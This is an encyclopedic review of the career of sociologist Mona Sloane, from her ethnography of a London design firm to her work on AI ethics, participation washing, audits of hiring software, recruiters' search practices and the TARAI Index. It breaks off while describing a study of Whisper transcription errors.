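# Mona Sloane: the career of a sociologist of AI

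## Career in outline and sociological training in London

Mona Sloane is a sociologist who studies how people design, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). She directs the Sloane Lab at the University of Virginia, where she holds an assistant professorship shared between data science and media studies. She trained at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), and her first subject was the work of architects and interior designers. She turned to AI in about 2018 and has since written, often with co-authors, about hiring software, speech recognition, motion capture and the regulation of AI.

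The dates below follow Sloane's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), which covers all the main posts but is her own account. Other pages are consistent with it where they overlap. The programme for a talk Sloane (2019) gave in Tübingen lists her at New York University (NYU), and NYU Tandon's *To make AI fair, here’s what we must learn to do*, a notice about an article from May 2022, describes her as an adjunct professor.

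| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | BA, communication and cultural management | Zeppelin University, Friedrichshafen |
| 2012 | MSc, sociology | LSE |
| 2012–2016 | Co-founder and programme manager, Configuring Light | LSE |
| 2017 | PhD, sociology | LSE |
| 2018 | Postdoctoral researcher | University of the Arts London |
| 2018– | Fellow, Institute for Public Knowledge | NYU |
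| 2019–2022 | Adjunct assistant professor, Tandon School of Engineering | NYU |
| 2020–2022 | Postdoctoral researcher, AI Center | University of Tübingen |
| 2022–2023 | Research assistant professor, Tandon; senior research scientist, Center for Responsible AI | NYU |
| 2023– | Assistant professor; director of the Sloane Lab | University of Virginia |

Sloane uses some terms from her London years throughout her later work. Ethnography is research done by spending long periods among people at work or at home, watching, talking and taking notes. A social practice is a routine way of doing something that people share, made up of skills, materials and meanings. Cooking, for instance, requires knife skills, a knife and an idea of what counts as a meal. A sociotechnical view treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as one system.

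### Eleven months at StudioFour

Sloane wrote her doctoral thesis, *Producing Space*, under the supervision of Fran Tonkiss and Mike Savage and submitted it in August 2017. Sloane (2017) examines how designers turn an idea for a space into something they can sell, long before anyone builds it. She uses the term "spatial design" rather than "architecture" because the people she studied moved freely between buildings and interiors and repeatedly told her they were all designers.

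They worked at a London firm that Sloane calls StudioFour. It designed hotels, schools, student housing and master plans, and it was large for its trade, with a core staff of 100 to 120 (another chapter of the thesis gives 80 to 100). Sloane wanted a large, profitable firm, so that business would be part of the daily routine, and one the public had never heard of, because such firms produce most of the buildings people use. The choice was also practical, since she had done her master's research there in 2012 and the head of interior design was willing to let her back in.

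The fieldwork ran from April 2014 to February 2015. Sloane based herself with two of the firm's eight teams, student accommodation and interior design, and had her own desk. At first she came two days a week and mostly sat and listened, which made everyone uncomfortable because the designers felt they had to look after her. She switched to half-day visits and followed particular projects, which gave her something to ask about.

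Sloane still faced a deeper difficulty, because designers do much of their work alone and in silence. Often the only sound in the room was the clicking of mice. She began going over to ask people what was on their screens. She also took minutes, carried things and searched the web for pictures of "micro-architecture" for a new project. One morning the youngest designer on the student accommodation team came in early to teach her SketchUp, a drawing program. After an hour and a half, Sloane still could not draw the simplest block. She gave up learning design software and accepted that she would depend on conversation.

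The episode affects how to read the findings, because Sloane's stated aim was to build theory mainly from what designers do rather than what they say, yet for their hours at the screen she had largely their own explanations. Her other material partly makes up for this. She had about 150 pages of field notes and around 20 recorded interviews, and she also collected drawings, emails, client briefs and samples of brick, stone and carpet. She then coded the notes and transcripts, giving each passage a short label so that she could follow a theme across all of them, and ended up with 200 codes. Because coding separates remarks from their context, she then reassembled everything by date, printed it and bound it in two large folders.

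### Mediation, materials and commerce

Sloane argues that the designer's main job is mediation. A designer has to find a form that meets enough of the demands of the client, the planning authority, the builder, the budget and future users. The chief tool for this is the "concept", a package of drawings, reference pictures and a story about the future building. The client, the engineers and the designers can all work from the same concept even though each wants something different from it. The designers revise it until the client approves it, and then the project can proceed and the studio can bill the client.

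The thesis opens with a designer called Michael (all names are pseudonyms) who is worried about bricks. He was turning an old town hall into student housing, with new buildings beside it. The planners had approved the scheme on the understanding that the new buildings would be largely of brick, to blend into the street, but the price of a thousand bricks had since risen from £600 to about £1,500. This one choice of material therefore involved appearance, planning and cost. Designers also use samples to guess how a surface will affect the bodies of future occupants, and they sort those occupants into types as they do so. Sloane argues that this knowledge of materials is a large part of what makes a designer competent, and that earlier sociologists of architecture had mostly overlooked it.

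Sloane sees commerce as just as much a part of the craft. StudioFour constantly had to pitch for work. Its designers learned how to present a portfolio, calculate a fee for a project in several stages, and look after the firm's reputation while disagreeing about whether it needed a "brand". Sloane treats the market as something that firms help to make through such routines, not simply as a force acting on creative people from outside.

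This puts her at odds with two established ways of studying design, one of which starts from a critique of capitalism. Writers such as Peggy Deamer and Keller Easterling describe architects who have lost control of building to contractors and global capital, and Deamer adds that much architectural work is uncreative and insecure. Sloane calls these critiques important but thinks they make a poor starting point for fieldwork. They tend to divide the world into ideal spaces led by architects and capitalist spaces led by contractors and clients, and a researcher who assumes this division will not notice how designers work with a budget as well as against it. She prefers what the sociologist Ignacio Farías calls inquiry, an investigation that does not assume beforehand where power lies.

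Sloane also criticizes actor-network theory, which describes social life as networks in which things as well as people can act. She credits Albena Yaneva, who used the theory in an ethnography of Rem Koolhaas's architecture office, with bringing models and materials into the analysis. But Yaneva deliberately set aside designers' theories and ideologies to concentrate on their practices, and Sloane thinks this leaves out too much. In her view, design is intentional problem-solving, so an account that spreads agency evenly over people and objects cannot explain why a designer chose one thing and not another. As an alternative, she combines practice theory with the pragmatism of the sociologist Antoine Hennion, who takes objects seriously as the people handling them define them. She acknowledges that Hennion says practice is not central to his pragmatism, but she joins the two because designers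 spend their days linking ideas to materials.

The case against actor-network theory seems the stronger of the two. A critic in Deamer's camp could reply that Sloane sees builders and occupants only from the designers' point of view, and that anyone who studies a successful firm from the inside is likely to find that its members have some freedom to act. Sloane partly concedes this by ending the thesis with a call for research on design within wider structures of power. By then she had spent some years on a project that was about inequality from the start.

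### Configuring Light

That project was Configuring Light/Staging the Social, a research programme at LSE. According to LSE, the sociologists Don Slater and Sloane, both of LSE, and Joanne Entwistle of King's College London founded it in late 2012. Their premise was that light is, in the words of LSE Cities, the university's urban research centre, "the infrastructure of everyday life". People arrange their evenings around it without thinking about who put it there or why.

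In a 2015 post for the LSE Impact Blog, the founders described a softly lit street in Westminster. It has no harsh lamps because nobody regards it as a problem area, so its residents have less light pollution and a pretty street that feels calm and safe. The founders concluded that "darkness has become a luxury good in London". Assumptions about crime and types of neighbourhood influence lighting policy, and they go unchallenged because nobody states them. Sloane applied the argument to council estates in an article for *The Guardian* in May 2016, the same month that the three published a report on social inequalities in public lighting.

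The programme also tried to change how lighting designers work. Its main trial took place on the Whitecross Estate in London, which belongs to the housing association Peabody and has 1,200 residents. *Workshop*, LSE Cities' call for participants, scheduled five days in October 2014 to teach designers, architects and planners social research methods. According to *Social Research in Lighting Design*, by Slater, Sloane and colleagues, each group studied how people used one site on the estate, designed lighting in response and presented the design to an audience that included residents and Peabody staff. The Italian manufacturer iGuzzini sponsored the lamps for the mock-ups.

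It is harder to say how much the residents gained. Slater and colleagues report benefits for them, for Peabody and for the lighting profession. But before talks Slater and Sloane were due to give in Australia in March 2015, the Australian news site The Fifth Estate reported that the team was still discussing with Peabody how to carry out some of the designs. The workshops continued after Sloane's involvement ended. A later LSE book on the series lists Slater, Entwistle and the lighting designer Elettra Bordonaro as the team and thanks Sloane for her part in its early days.

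### From design to AI

Sloane wrote parts of the thesis abroad, during two visits that she lists as a stay at the African Centre for Cities in Cape Town in 2016 and one at a Berkeley centre for the study of science, technology and medicine in 2017. In 2018 she took up a postdoctoral post at the University of the Arts London. During these years she began using the word "inequality" in the titles of her work on design. In 2019 she and N. Beecham edited an issue of the journal *Design Issues* on "design inequalities", which included her article on the politics of materials in spatial design.

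Sloane's first substantial text on AI, *Making artificial intelligence socially just*, appeared on an LSE blog in the middle of this, on 6 July 2018. She wrote it in response to a rush of public money into AI and an equally sudden interest in its ethics. Britain had announced an AI deal worth £1 billion and a new Centre for Data Ethics. The European Commission had appointed experts to draft ethical guidelines, and the London company DeepMind had opened an ethics unit. Sloane argued that "ethics" and "bias" are inadequate concepts, though she did not object to any of these initiatives in particular.

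Part of the trouble is that people use "bias" in two senses and misunderstand each other. In machine learning, it means that data diverge systematically from the population they are supposed to represent; in law, it means that a decision-maker leans towards or against one party. More importantly, one can find and correct a bias in a dataset without asking what history of discrimination produced it, and Sloane wants that history at the centre. She counts as AI inequality the pollution and working conditions involved in making the hardware, the concentration of expertise in a few countries and the uneven effects of automation on jobs, none of which shows up as a statistical skew in a model's output.

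She concludes from this that governments should fund social scientists and appoint them to the new advisory bodies, where they were scarce. Ethics and values, she writes, are "something people do (with or without machines)", not abstract concepts that programmers can code into a system, and social scientists study what people do. She also asks for openness about the data behind a system as well as its algorithm, for public education that covers the politics of AI, and for an impartial regulator. The post ends with a call to "co-opt the AI discourse" by using the attention AI attracts to press older questions about power and democracy. Sloane also cited critics who expected the excitement to cool soon into an "AI winter". That did not happen, but her argument hardly depends on the forecast, and the questions about jobs and concentrated power have become more pressing as the technology has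 improved.

Sloane (2019) takes a sharper tone a year later in *Inequality Is the Name of the Game*, which won the best paper award at the Weizenbaum Conference in Berlin. She calls the enthusiasm for ethics a smokescreen behind which business carries on as usual. She divides the existing ethical remedies into policy and technological approaches, and proposes treating algorithmic harm as a matter of social inequality instead. She draws on research into how data classify people, human agency in design, and intersectional inequality, meaning how disadvantages of race, class and gender combine. The paper ends with practical steps to put social justice at the centre of technology policy and computer science teaching.

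Sloane's emphasis on human agency comes directly from the thesis. If designers' intentions matter, then discrimination by an algorithm can be traced to a workplace with its own deadlines, clients and habits. In the Tübingen talk of May 2019, Sloane attributed AI discrimination to how people organise AI design, and asked which social science tools machine learning practitioners might need. Configuring Light had addressed nearly the same question about lighting designers. The lighting work also provided the model for this argument, in which a decision that looks technical rests on an unspoken judgement about what kind of people live in a place.

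The "smokescreen" charge is harder to reconcile with Sloane's earlier work. In 2017 Sloane had warned against approaching designers with a judgment about commerce already made, but by 2019 Sloane was judging a whole industry's ethics. A defender of that industry's ethicists could add that justice is itself an ethical idea, and that someone has to measure bias in a dataset before anyone can trace its source. Sloane's case is strongest against institutions that publish principles and change nothing else. Finding out how many do this would require observing them at work, and neither text draws on fieldwork among people who build or use AI. Sloane began that fieldwork with interviews at German start-ups and later studied recruiters.

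## Research at New York University and Tübingen, 2018 to 2023

Between 2018 and 2023 Sloane usually held several posts at once, mostly in different parts of NYU. She arrived as a fellow of the Institute for Public Knowledge, a social science centre where she ran the Co-Opting AI events. She taught as an adjunct at the Tandon School of Engineering until 2022, when she became a research assistant professor in its department of technology, culture and society. She was also a senior research scientist at Tandon's Center for Responsible AI.

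The starting date of the Center post is unclear. Sloane's CV gives 2022 to 2023, but two biographies that seem to be earlier already mention it. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Mona Sloane, Ph.D* is about a virtual fellowship in Berlin from October to December 2021, and NYU Tisch School of the Arts' undated *Mona Sloane* describes her as still an adjunct. She was probably working at the Center by late 2021, and the CV may give only the dates of a later, more formal appointment.

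From 2021 to 2023 Sloane was founding director of This Is Not A Drill, a programme at the Tisch School of the Arts. She had thought of it during a fellowship at Tisch the year before. NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge, in its biography *Mona Sloane*, describes the programme as developing "a public pedagogy on art, equity, technology and the climate emergency". A Tisch fund gave it $240,000, and it put on exhibitions in September 2022 and September 2023.

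At the same time, Sloane worked for the AI Center of the University of Tübingen in Germany. The CV lists this as a postdoctoral position, though people often call it a fellowship. It then lists an affiliation with the university's faculty of economics and social sciences until 2024.

### Participation and participation washing

Sloane's most frequent co-author in these years was Emanuel Moss, an anthropologist at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Moss had studied "ethics owners", the employees whom Silicon Valley companies put in charge of ethical questions. In 2020 the two wrote a short paper, *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, with Olaitan Awomolo of Temple University and Laura Forlano of the Illinois Institute of Technology. The organisers of a machine learning workshop had asked for systems that were more democratic, cooperative and participatory.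 Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) shared that aim but doubted that adding participation to the design process would achieve it.

They begin by pointing out that many people already participate in machine learning. Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset that was foundational to modern image recognition, and online pieceworkers labelled them. Web users also label images when they sort photographs in a reCAPTCHA, a test to prove they are human. They call this "participation as work", and people often do it without pay or consent.

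Participation as consultation is closer to what most people mean by participation. For example, planners hold a workshop with residents and then design the project without them. Some cities require such a workshop before they grant a permit, so developers have to hold one even though they have no incentive to listen. Participation as justice means a long partnership in which the people affected share control over the design, or a campaign in which they resist it. One of the paper's examples is the residents' association of Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn, which fought its landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrance.

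Participation washing means presenting people's involvement as fair or empowering when they gain no real say or reward. Sloane and her three co-authors had seen it in international development, where agencies manufacture the consent of local communities, and in architecture, where consultation can lend legitimacy to an unjust plan. They expect it in machine learning because companies profit most when they can sell one product in many places at little extra cost. A consultation produces knowledge about only one place, so it becomes less useful as the product spreads to people who weren't consulted.

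The paper recommends that companies ask for consent before using people's clicks and corrections, let them opt out, and compensate those who contribute. Companies should also design each consultation for its own setting and keep a record of how it went. Those who claim to practise design justice should commit to it for the long term and budget for it. The paper also calls for a searchable database of failures of participation from every field of design.

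A longer conference version, *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022), complicates the first of these recommendations. It describes how Google, criticized for unbalanced image data, sent contractors into the streets to collect selfies from members of minority groups, offering small rewards and asking them to sign consent forms. Formally, this is close to what the 2020 text had asked for. But people in such schemes often cannot afford to refuse the money and often receive partial or misleading information. The 2022 paper also calls participation "necessarily extractive" at the level of design, development and deployment. If that is right, consent and payment can only reduce the harm, yet the paper repeats the recommendations almost unchanged.

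Another objection is that "participation" becomes too broad to be useful if it covers both a tenants' campaign and an absent-minded click. Sloane and her co-authors concede that nobody normally calls clicking participation. They reply that developers depend on people who click as closely as participatory designers depend on their collaborators, and that using the same word makes developers' obligation to them visible. The obligation seems real enough, though "unpaid work" would make it just as visible.

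Supporters of participatory AI accept the warning but draw a different conclusion. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that participation should grow because it can empower the marginalised communities that AI often harms, as long as developers are clear about what they mean by it. Data & Society (2023) adds the practical reason that AI built on flawed assumptions can leave people without wages or benefits they are due.

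The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 12 industry practitioners and public engagement experts, and found that staff who use participatory methods in commercial AI labs see them as a way to make the technology beneficial. But *Going public* (2023), the academic paper from the same study, reports that labs use the methods piecemeal and give participants no power to decide anything. The sample is small, but the finding fits the charge of participation washing well, except that the staff appear sincere.

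Companies and policymakers now commonly cite participation as an aspiration, according to *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. Sloane returned to the subject in February 2024 with "Controversies, contradictions, and 'participation' in AI", an article in *Big Data & Society*. By then, chatbots were a far larger example of participation as work than reCAPTCHA. Companies had trained them on material scraped from the web, so almost anyone who had posted anything online had contributed, willingly or not.

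### Ethics in German start-ups

Sloane led the Tübingen project, which the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded with €224,600. It let her check her 2019 charge that ethics was a smokescreen by finding out what firms do when they say they are doing ethics.

Sloane had planned to observe start-ups in person, as she had the London design studio, but the pandemic prevented this, so the team held interviews by video. In *German AI Start-Ups and “AI Ethics”*, Sloane and Zakrzewski (2022) report on the 64 interviews they had completed by December 2021, all but four of them in German. Founders and co-founders made up 64% of the interviewees and employees 30%, while the rest worked for start-up associations or accelerators. The team found interviewees through the German AI business association, the university, industry events and personal contacts.

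Each interview covered seven topics, from the company's technology to regulation. Abstract questions about how "ethics" took shape in a firm had not worked well, so the researchers asked interviewees to picture the company as a set of connected spheres and stick imaginary notes marked "ethics" wherever ethics played a part. They then coded the transcripts, starting with the three elements of a social practice and developing the categories from the material.

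Sloane and Zakrzewski found ten principles in the interviews and discuss the two most prominent, keeping the German terms because of their history. *Mitbestimmung*, or co-determination, means that employees have a say in running the company. *Verantwortung* means responsibility. They describe the business needs each principle serves, the stories people tell to justify it, the objects and routines that put it into effect, and its cultural origins. They call this analysis an "anatomy" of AI ethics.

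The best example comes from a start-up that used computer vision to improve factory production. Its employees wanted to be able to refuse military clients. Management set up a three-person ethics council, which surveyed the staff about their concerns and turned the answers into a spreadsheet. Employees scored each new client or project, and the company averaged the scores. A low average was acceptable. The council discussed cases slightly above the threshold, and senior management rejected extreme ones outright.

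The founders still made each decision, however. One explained that the company depended on young people who would work for less, "because we cannot pay them that much money", so it had to offer a pleasant environment, with free beer, cereal and "real participation". The scheme is hard to judge by the standards of Sloane's own paper on participation. It gave employees something they had asked for and could change which clients the firm took on, but their say was limited and also served as a substitute for pay.

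*Verantwortung* (responsibility) mostly meant that companies expected people to speak up. In one firm, employees cooked together in the company kitchen, discussed questions such as whether an automatic door might injure someone, and shared their points with the rest of the company in a newsletter. In another, a voluntary group drafted an ethics strategy during working hours. One member said the group attracted the people AI was most likely to harm, such as women and queer people. Companies also valued responsibility as marketing, because clients found AI hard to understand and wanted reassurance.

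A system like this works only if speaking up is safe. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that people in technology companies take on great personal risk when they raise ethics issues, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. Sloane and Zakrzewski acknowledge that their German sample leans towards founders and towards firms already interested in ethics. A sample weighted towards founders is poorly suited to detecting this risk, because founders are unlikely to hear why an employee kept quiet.

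Their historical claim is more doubtful. They trace *Mitbestimmung* back through the works councils that German law established in 1920 to the medieval guilds, and argue that the tradition survives in start-ups as "ethics", even though start-up employees tend not to belong to unions. The idea is attractive, but staff at Google also protested against military work in 2018, without any such tradition. Showing that the German case is distinctive would require a comparison with another country, and they do call for research in other cultures.

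The study weakens the smokescreen charge, or at least complicates it. These companies' ethics were rarely altruistic, since they helped with recruiting, reassuring clients and complying with data protection law. But they also produced routines that could lead a firm to turn work away. Sloane and Zakrzewski conclude that new methods for fairness or transparency "stick" better when they fit a company's existing routines, and they offer questions to help firms find that fit. The risk is that a method chosen because it fits will leave the founders' control unchanged.

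### Hiring software and its assumptions

Sloane's other main subject in these years was software that assesses job applicants. Most algorithmic audits of such tools, which are structured tests of whether an automated system does what its makers claim and whom it may harm, checked whether the tools favoured one sex or race. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argued that this left out a more basic question: whether the tools measured anything at all. Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics at the time.

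An auditor could adjust software that judges applicants' trustworthiness from video interviews until men and women scored equally well. The software would still depend on the belief that a face reveals character, which has little scientific support and recalls physiognomy, the old pseudo-science of reading character from people's features. An audit that measured only group differences would in effect certify the software.

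The three authors therefore propose a matrix with seven entries: the tool's name, the stage of hiring at which employers use it, its goal, its data, how it works, the assumption behind it, and the intellectual history of that assumption. For Pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play games, they trace this history to eugenicists' belief that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it. The history seems the least useful entry, because a test with disreputable origins may still predict who will do a job well, and only evidence about performance can show whether it does. The entry for assumptions is more useful because it can lead to an experiment. Humantic AI, for instance, derives a personality profile from a résumé or a social media page, on the assumption that personality is stable. If so, a person's score should not depend on the résumé's file format.

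A larger NYU group tested this. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at Tandon, was principal investigator on the main grants. Hilke Schellmann, an investigative journalist who teaches at NYU, had been testing hiring tools for her reporting, and had found that one automated phone interview gave an English competence score to a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese. She and Sloane had won a $20,000 seed grant for work on the subject in 2020. The group started from an idea in Sloane's work with Moss and Chowdhury, which was to test vendors against their own assumptions.

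In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) examined two products, Humantic AI and Crystal. They recruited 94 graduate students in data science, engineering and mathematics, most of whom supplied a résumé and a LinkedIn profile. The team bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000 and ran the tests from November 2020 to September 2021. Humantic AI noticed after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, and so gave up possible access to the company's data and models.

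Both products score people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, four traits from a commercial scheme called DiSC. Humantic AI also scores the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists use more widely. The publisher of DiSC advises against using it to screen applicants. The researchers scored each participant twice, changing one thing about the input, and checked whether the participants ranked in the same order both times. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They took 0.90 as the minimum for a test used to make decisions about individuals. The ranges below run from the least to the most stable trait.

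| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | above 0.98 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | as low as 0.09 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Same résumé a month later | identical scores | above 0.96 |
| LinkedIn profile seven to ten months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal gave two people a steadiness score of about 30 for a plain-text résumé and about 60 for the same résumé as a PDF. For two others, the scores were reversed. The last row needs some caution because people update their profiles over several months, although a new job title should hardly change someone's personality. Humantic AI's two runs for added LinkedIn addresses were also four months apart, but its scores barely changed over one month, so time is unlikely to be the main cause.

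The cause was that Humantic AI permanently linked an email address and a LinkedIn address when both appeared in a résumé. When the researchers submitted a page containing only such an email address, the software returned the personality from the LinkedIn profile. In one case it had linked a participant's profile to a referee's email address. The opt-out on the company's website appeared to do nothing.

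Psychologists distinguish between reliability, which is consistency, and validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms for everyone is reliable but not valid. A scale that shows 60 and then 80 for the same person cannot be right both times. In classical test theory, a score is the sum of a true value and an error, so if the true value has not changed, any difference between two scores is error. The correlation between two equally good versions of a test gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait. The score's correlation with anything else, including job performance, cannot exceed the square root of that share. Crystal's dominance scores from résumés and LinkedIn profiles had a correlation of 0.23, so the ceiling would be about 0.48, and the actual correlation could well be zero.

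Both products let employers rank one candidate's résumé against another's LinkedIn profile. It would therefore not help employers much if the résumé were a good source and LinkedIn a bad one, which a vendor might argue and the audit cannot rule out. The audit's more serious limits are that the participants were all technical students at one university and that the team had no access to employers' decisions, so they could not say whom the errors put at a disadvantage.

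The results describe the two products as they were in 2020 and 2021, and the law has changed since then. The European Union's AI Act, still a proposal when both papers appeared, became law in 2024 and classes recruitment systems as high-risk. In July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. The auditors compare outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity, so a personality score that changes with the file format could pass if it was equally inaccurate for every group. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury had warned of this gap.

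Audits mainly help outsiders judge a tool, but the recruiters who use one every day need to understand its results. Sloane addressed this need with Stoyanovich and three others in *Introducing contextual transparency for automated decision systems* (Sloane, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2023). They argue that no explanation can be perfect for everybody, and propose contextual transparency, which means explaining a system in the form that a particular group of users needs for its decisions. Drawing on a study of recruiters that was still under way, they designed a prototype "nutritional label" for software that ranks candidates, such as LinkedIn Recruiter. The label is a short standard summary, like the one on a food packet.

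NYU Tandon's announcement, *Better transparency*, went further and stated that LinkedIn Recruiter would work better if recruiters knew exactly how it produced its search results. The paper's argument does not require so strong a claim. A recruiter who understands a ranking may still follow it, for lack of time or because a manager expects it, so the value of a label depends on how free recruiters are to use their own judgement.

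## The University of Virginia and the Sloane Lab, from 2023

Sloane moved to the University of Virginia (UVA) in 2023 and continued her study of recruiters there. She holds a joint post in the School of Data Science and the Department of Media Studies, and has taught data ethics to undergraduates and thesis writing to master's students. The School of Data Science lists her as a faculty co-lead of the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab, part of UVA's Karsh Institute of Democracy. Her CV lists two fellowships for this role, $50,000 in 2023 and $25,000 in 2025.

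She kept some ties to NYU. She is still a fellow of the Institute for Public Knowledge and has the courtesy title of research professor at Tandon. Her Virginia biography also lists her as a current fellow of The GovLab, but according to her CV that fellowship ended in 2023.

The Sloane Lab is a small group that studies how technology, particularly AI, affects the organisation of social life. Its name is older than Sloane's post at Virginia. She probably began using it at NYU in early 2022, as a label for her own work. Her CV lists only NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge as host of a Co-Opting AI event on 7 December 2021, but adds the Sloane Lab for the next one, on 3 February 2022. She could have added the name to old entries later, but then it would be odd for it to start partway through the series.

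The Sloane Lab became a staffed group only in Virginia. In August 2024, the UVA School of Data Science announced in *UVA Research Group Examining AI and Job Recruitment Expands* that the lab had hired its first postdoctoral researcher, Ellen Simpson, who had just finished a doctorate in information science at the University of Colorado. Simpson has since become an assistant professor at the University of Alaska Southeast. Ryan Ermovick and Michael Amadi worked as research assistants. Roshni Raveendhran of UVA's business school and Sarah Lebovitz of its commerce school collaborated on the recruiting project.

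Most of the lab's money comes from grants for particular projects. A $100,000 fellowship from a collaboration between the business and data science schools, together with Sloane's start-up fund, paid for the work on recruiting. The motion capture research began with $60,000 that Sloane won in 2022, while still at NYU, from a technology ethics lab that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame. A $31,700 UVA grant went to a project on AI in climate science.

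### Recruiters and their search strings

Sloane published her argument about recruiters in April 2025 as *Boolean Clashes*, an opinion piece in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. It concerns low-volume recruiting, where suitable people are scarce and the recruiter has to search for them. Recruiters traditionally search with Boolean strings, which join keywords with AND, OR and NOT. For example, "(Python OR Java) AND manager NOT intern" finds profiles that contain "manager" and at least one of the two programming languages, but not "intern".

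A good string can take a long time to write, but the recruiter can see what each word does. If a search returns too many people, the recruiter adds a term, checks who has dropped out and tries again. In Sloane's view, this is where recruiters exercise professional discretion, using their own judgement about who is right for a job.

AI-driven search gives recruiters less of that room because it interprets keywords instead of following them exactly. In Sloane's example, a recruiter includes "New York City" in a search because the candidate must live there for tax reasons. The system ranks people from Hoboken, New Jersey, first. A few hours later, the same search brings up people from the Hudson Valley. The recruiter cannot tell why, and changing one word at a time no longer helps.

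Employers often require recruiters to use these systems anyway. Recruiters know that the software learns from their clicks, so some try to confuse it by entering many different search strings, saving all the results in a spreadsheet and going through them by hand. Some guess candidates' race or gender from where they live or studied, to put together a diverse list. This work takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save and lets human bias back in. Sloane concludes that regulators should examine the whole hiring process, including how people use the software, and not only the software's outputs.

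The piece has no methods section and gives no figure for how many recruiters behave this way. It draws on an earlier conference paper by Sloane and on material from research participants. Interviews quoted by Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025) in *Human Resource Management and AI* provide some support. One technical recruiter told them that no AI tool had come close to being as useful for finding candidates as "just basic Boolean operators". A staffing manager complained that the AI in LinkedIn Recruiter limited what could be found.

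Another interview fits the argument less well. A senior recruiter disliked having to rate each interview answer as excellent, good, bad or poor, and asked "who am I to determine" how good an answer was. Simpson and colleagues treat this as a complaint about software that leaves no room for nuance. But the recruiter was also objecting to being asked for a judgement, so recruiters may not always want more discretion. More discretion is not always good for candidates either, since *Boolean Clashes* itself describes it as a way for bias to persist. The case for protecting discretion would be stronger with evidence that recruiters choose better, or more fairly, when they can see how a search works.

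### The TARAI Index

The lab's main product for recruiters is the Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI (TARAI) Index, a free online database of hiring software. It opened on 6 November 2025, according to UVA School of Data Science's *New Public Database Brings Transparency to AI Tools Used in Hiring*. The index applies contextual transparency, which Sloane had developed at NYU, to a whole market instead of a single product.

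Between 2021 and 2025, the researchers held more than 100 interviews with recruiters, other human resources staff and software developers in five countries. They listed the products interviewees mentioned and compared the list with the exhibitors at a large industry conference in Las Vegas. Among 1,069 exhibitors, they found 450 products relevant to recruiting. They kept the products that appeared in both sources or more than once in either, which left 113.

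Each entry records what a product does, what its maker claims for it, what assumptions lie behind it and how clearly the maker explains its AI. It also records whether the AI can eliminate applicants who fail a fixed requirement, score a skill, rank candidates, or do none of these. The researchers took this information from the companies' own websites, which they searched with Google and ChatGPT. They checked the results against the original text, compared notes and entered the data by hand. *The Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI (TARAI) Index* (Simpson and Sloane, 2025) describes two ways to view the data: a list for recruiters, sorted by stage of hiring, and a dashboard for researchers to compare products.

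One entry covers Textio, a program that helps employers write job advertisements and messages to candidates. It records the program's function, which is to check drafts for biased wording and to generate text. It also records the company's claims that this makes the writing more appealing and inclusive, and that its AI does not produce "slop". The program assumes that bias comes from the people who write and that software can correct it, which the researchers had to infer because Textio does not say so.

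The researchers rate a product's AI as "clear" if the website explains both its purpose and how it works, and "unclear" if it explains neither. They rate anything in between or vague as "somewhat clear", and give Textio's slogan "AI that doesn't suck" as an example of vagueness.

The entry for the payroll and personnel company ADP shows how this method can fail. The researchers had marked it "no AI". At a workshop, a human resources manager said this was confusing, because she used ADP's AI more than any other system's, to write job descriptions and to answer and filter applicants. The team looked again and found that ADP ranked candidates with its own tool, which they had mistaken for another company's add-on. Sloane had warned in her work on participation that consultation often changes nothing, but the team caught this error only because they had asked practitioners to test the database.

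TARAI also cannot show whether a tool works, because it relies on public information and, unlike the personality-prediction audit at NYU, does not test any software. A company could therefore earn a "clear" rating by explaining an unreliable product well. One recruiter told the researchers that some products were "vaporware", little more than a web page and a demonstration. Companies tend to keep full documentation for customers who talk to their sales staff, and they can rewrite a website without changing the software.

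The ratings may influence buyers more than the researchers intended. Two of the professionals who tried the database said they would look for "clear" products and take the top three or so to their managers. That would usefully reward companies for good explanations, but buyers could easily mistake a rating of the website for a rating of the product. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have added reasons for each rating, but buyers who don't read the reasons could still make that mistake.

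The Cavalier Daily's *U.Va.’s Sloane Lab explores how AI is used in the hiring process* reports that Sloane started this project at NYU. She obtained the funding and led the project with Simpson. Simpson is first author of both texts about the index. She told the student newspaper that much hiring technology addresses a problem that may not exist, while recruiters need help with an overwhelming amount of paperwork.

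### Invented text in speech transcription

The lab had to rely on what companies wrote about hiring software. A transcription service is easier to check, because anyone can play it a recording and compare the transcript with what the speaker said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran this check on Whisper, which OpenAI had released in September 2022. Allison Koenecke of Cornell University led the study. Its five authors included Sloane and Hilke Schellmann, the journalist who had worked with her on the hiring audit.

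The researchers used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive at Carnegie Mellon University. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to express oneself in speech. The sample's 437 speakers, some with aphasia and some in a control group without it, talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each.

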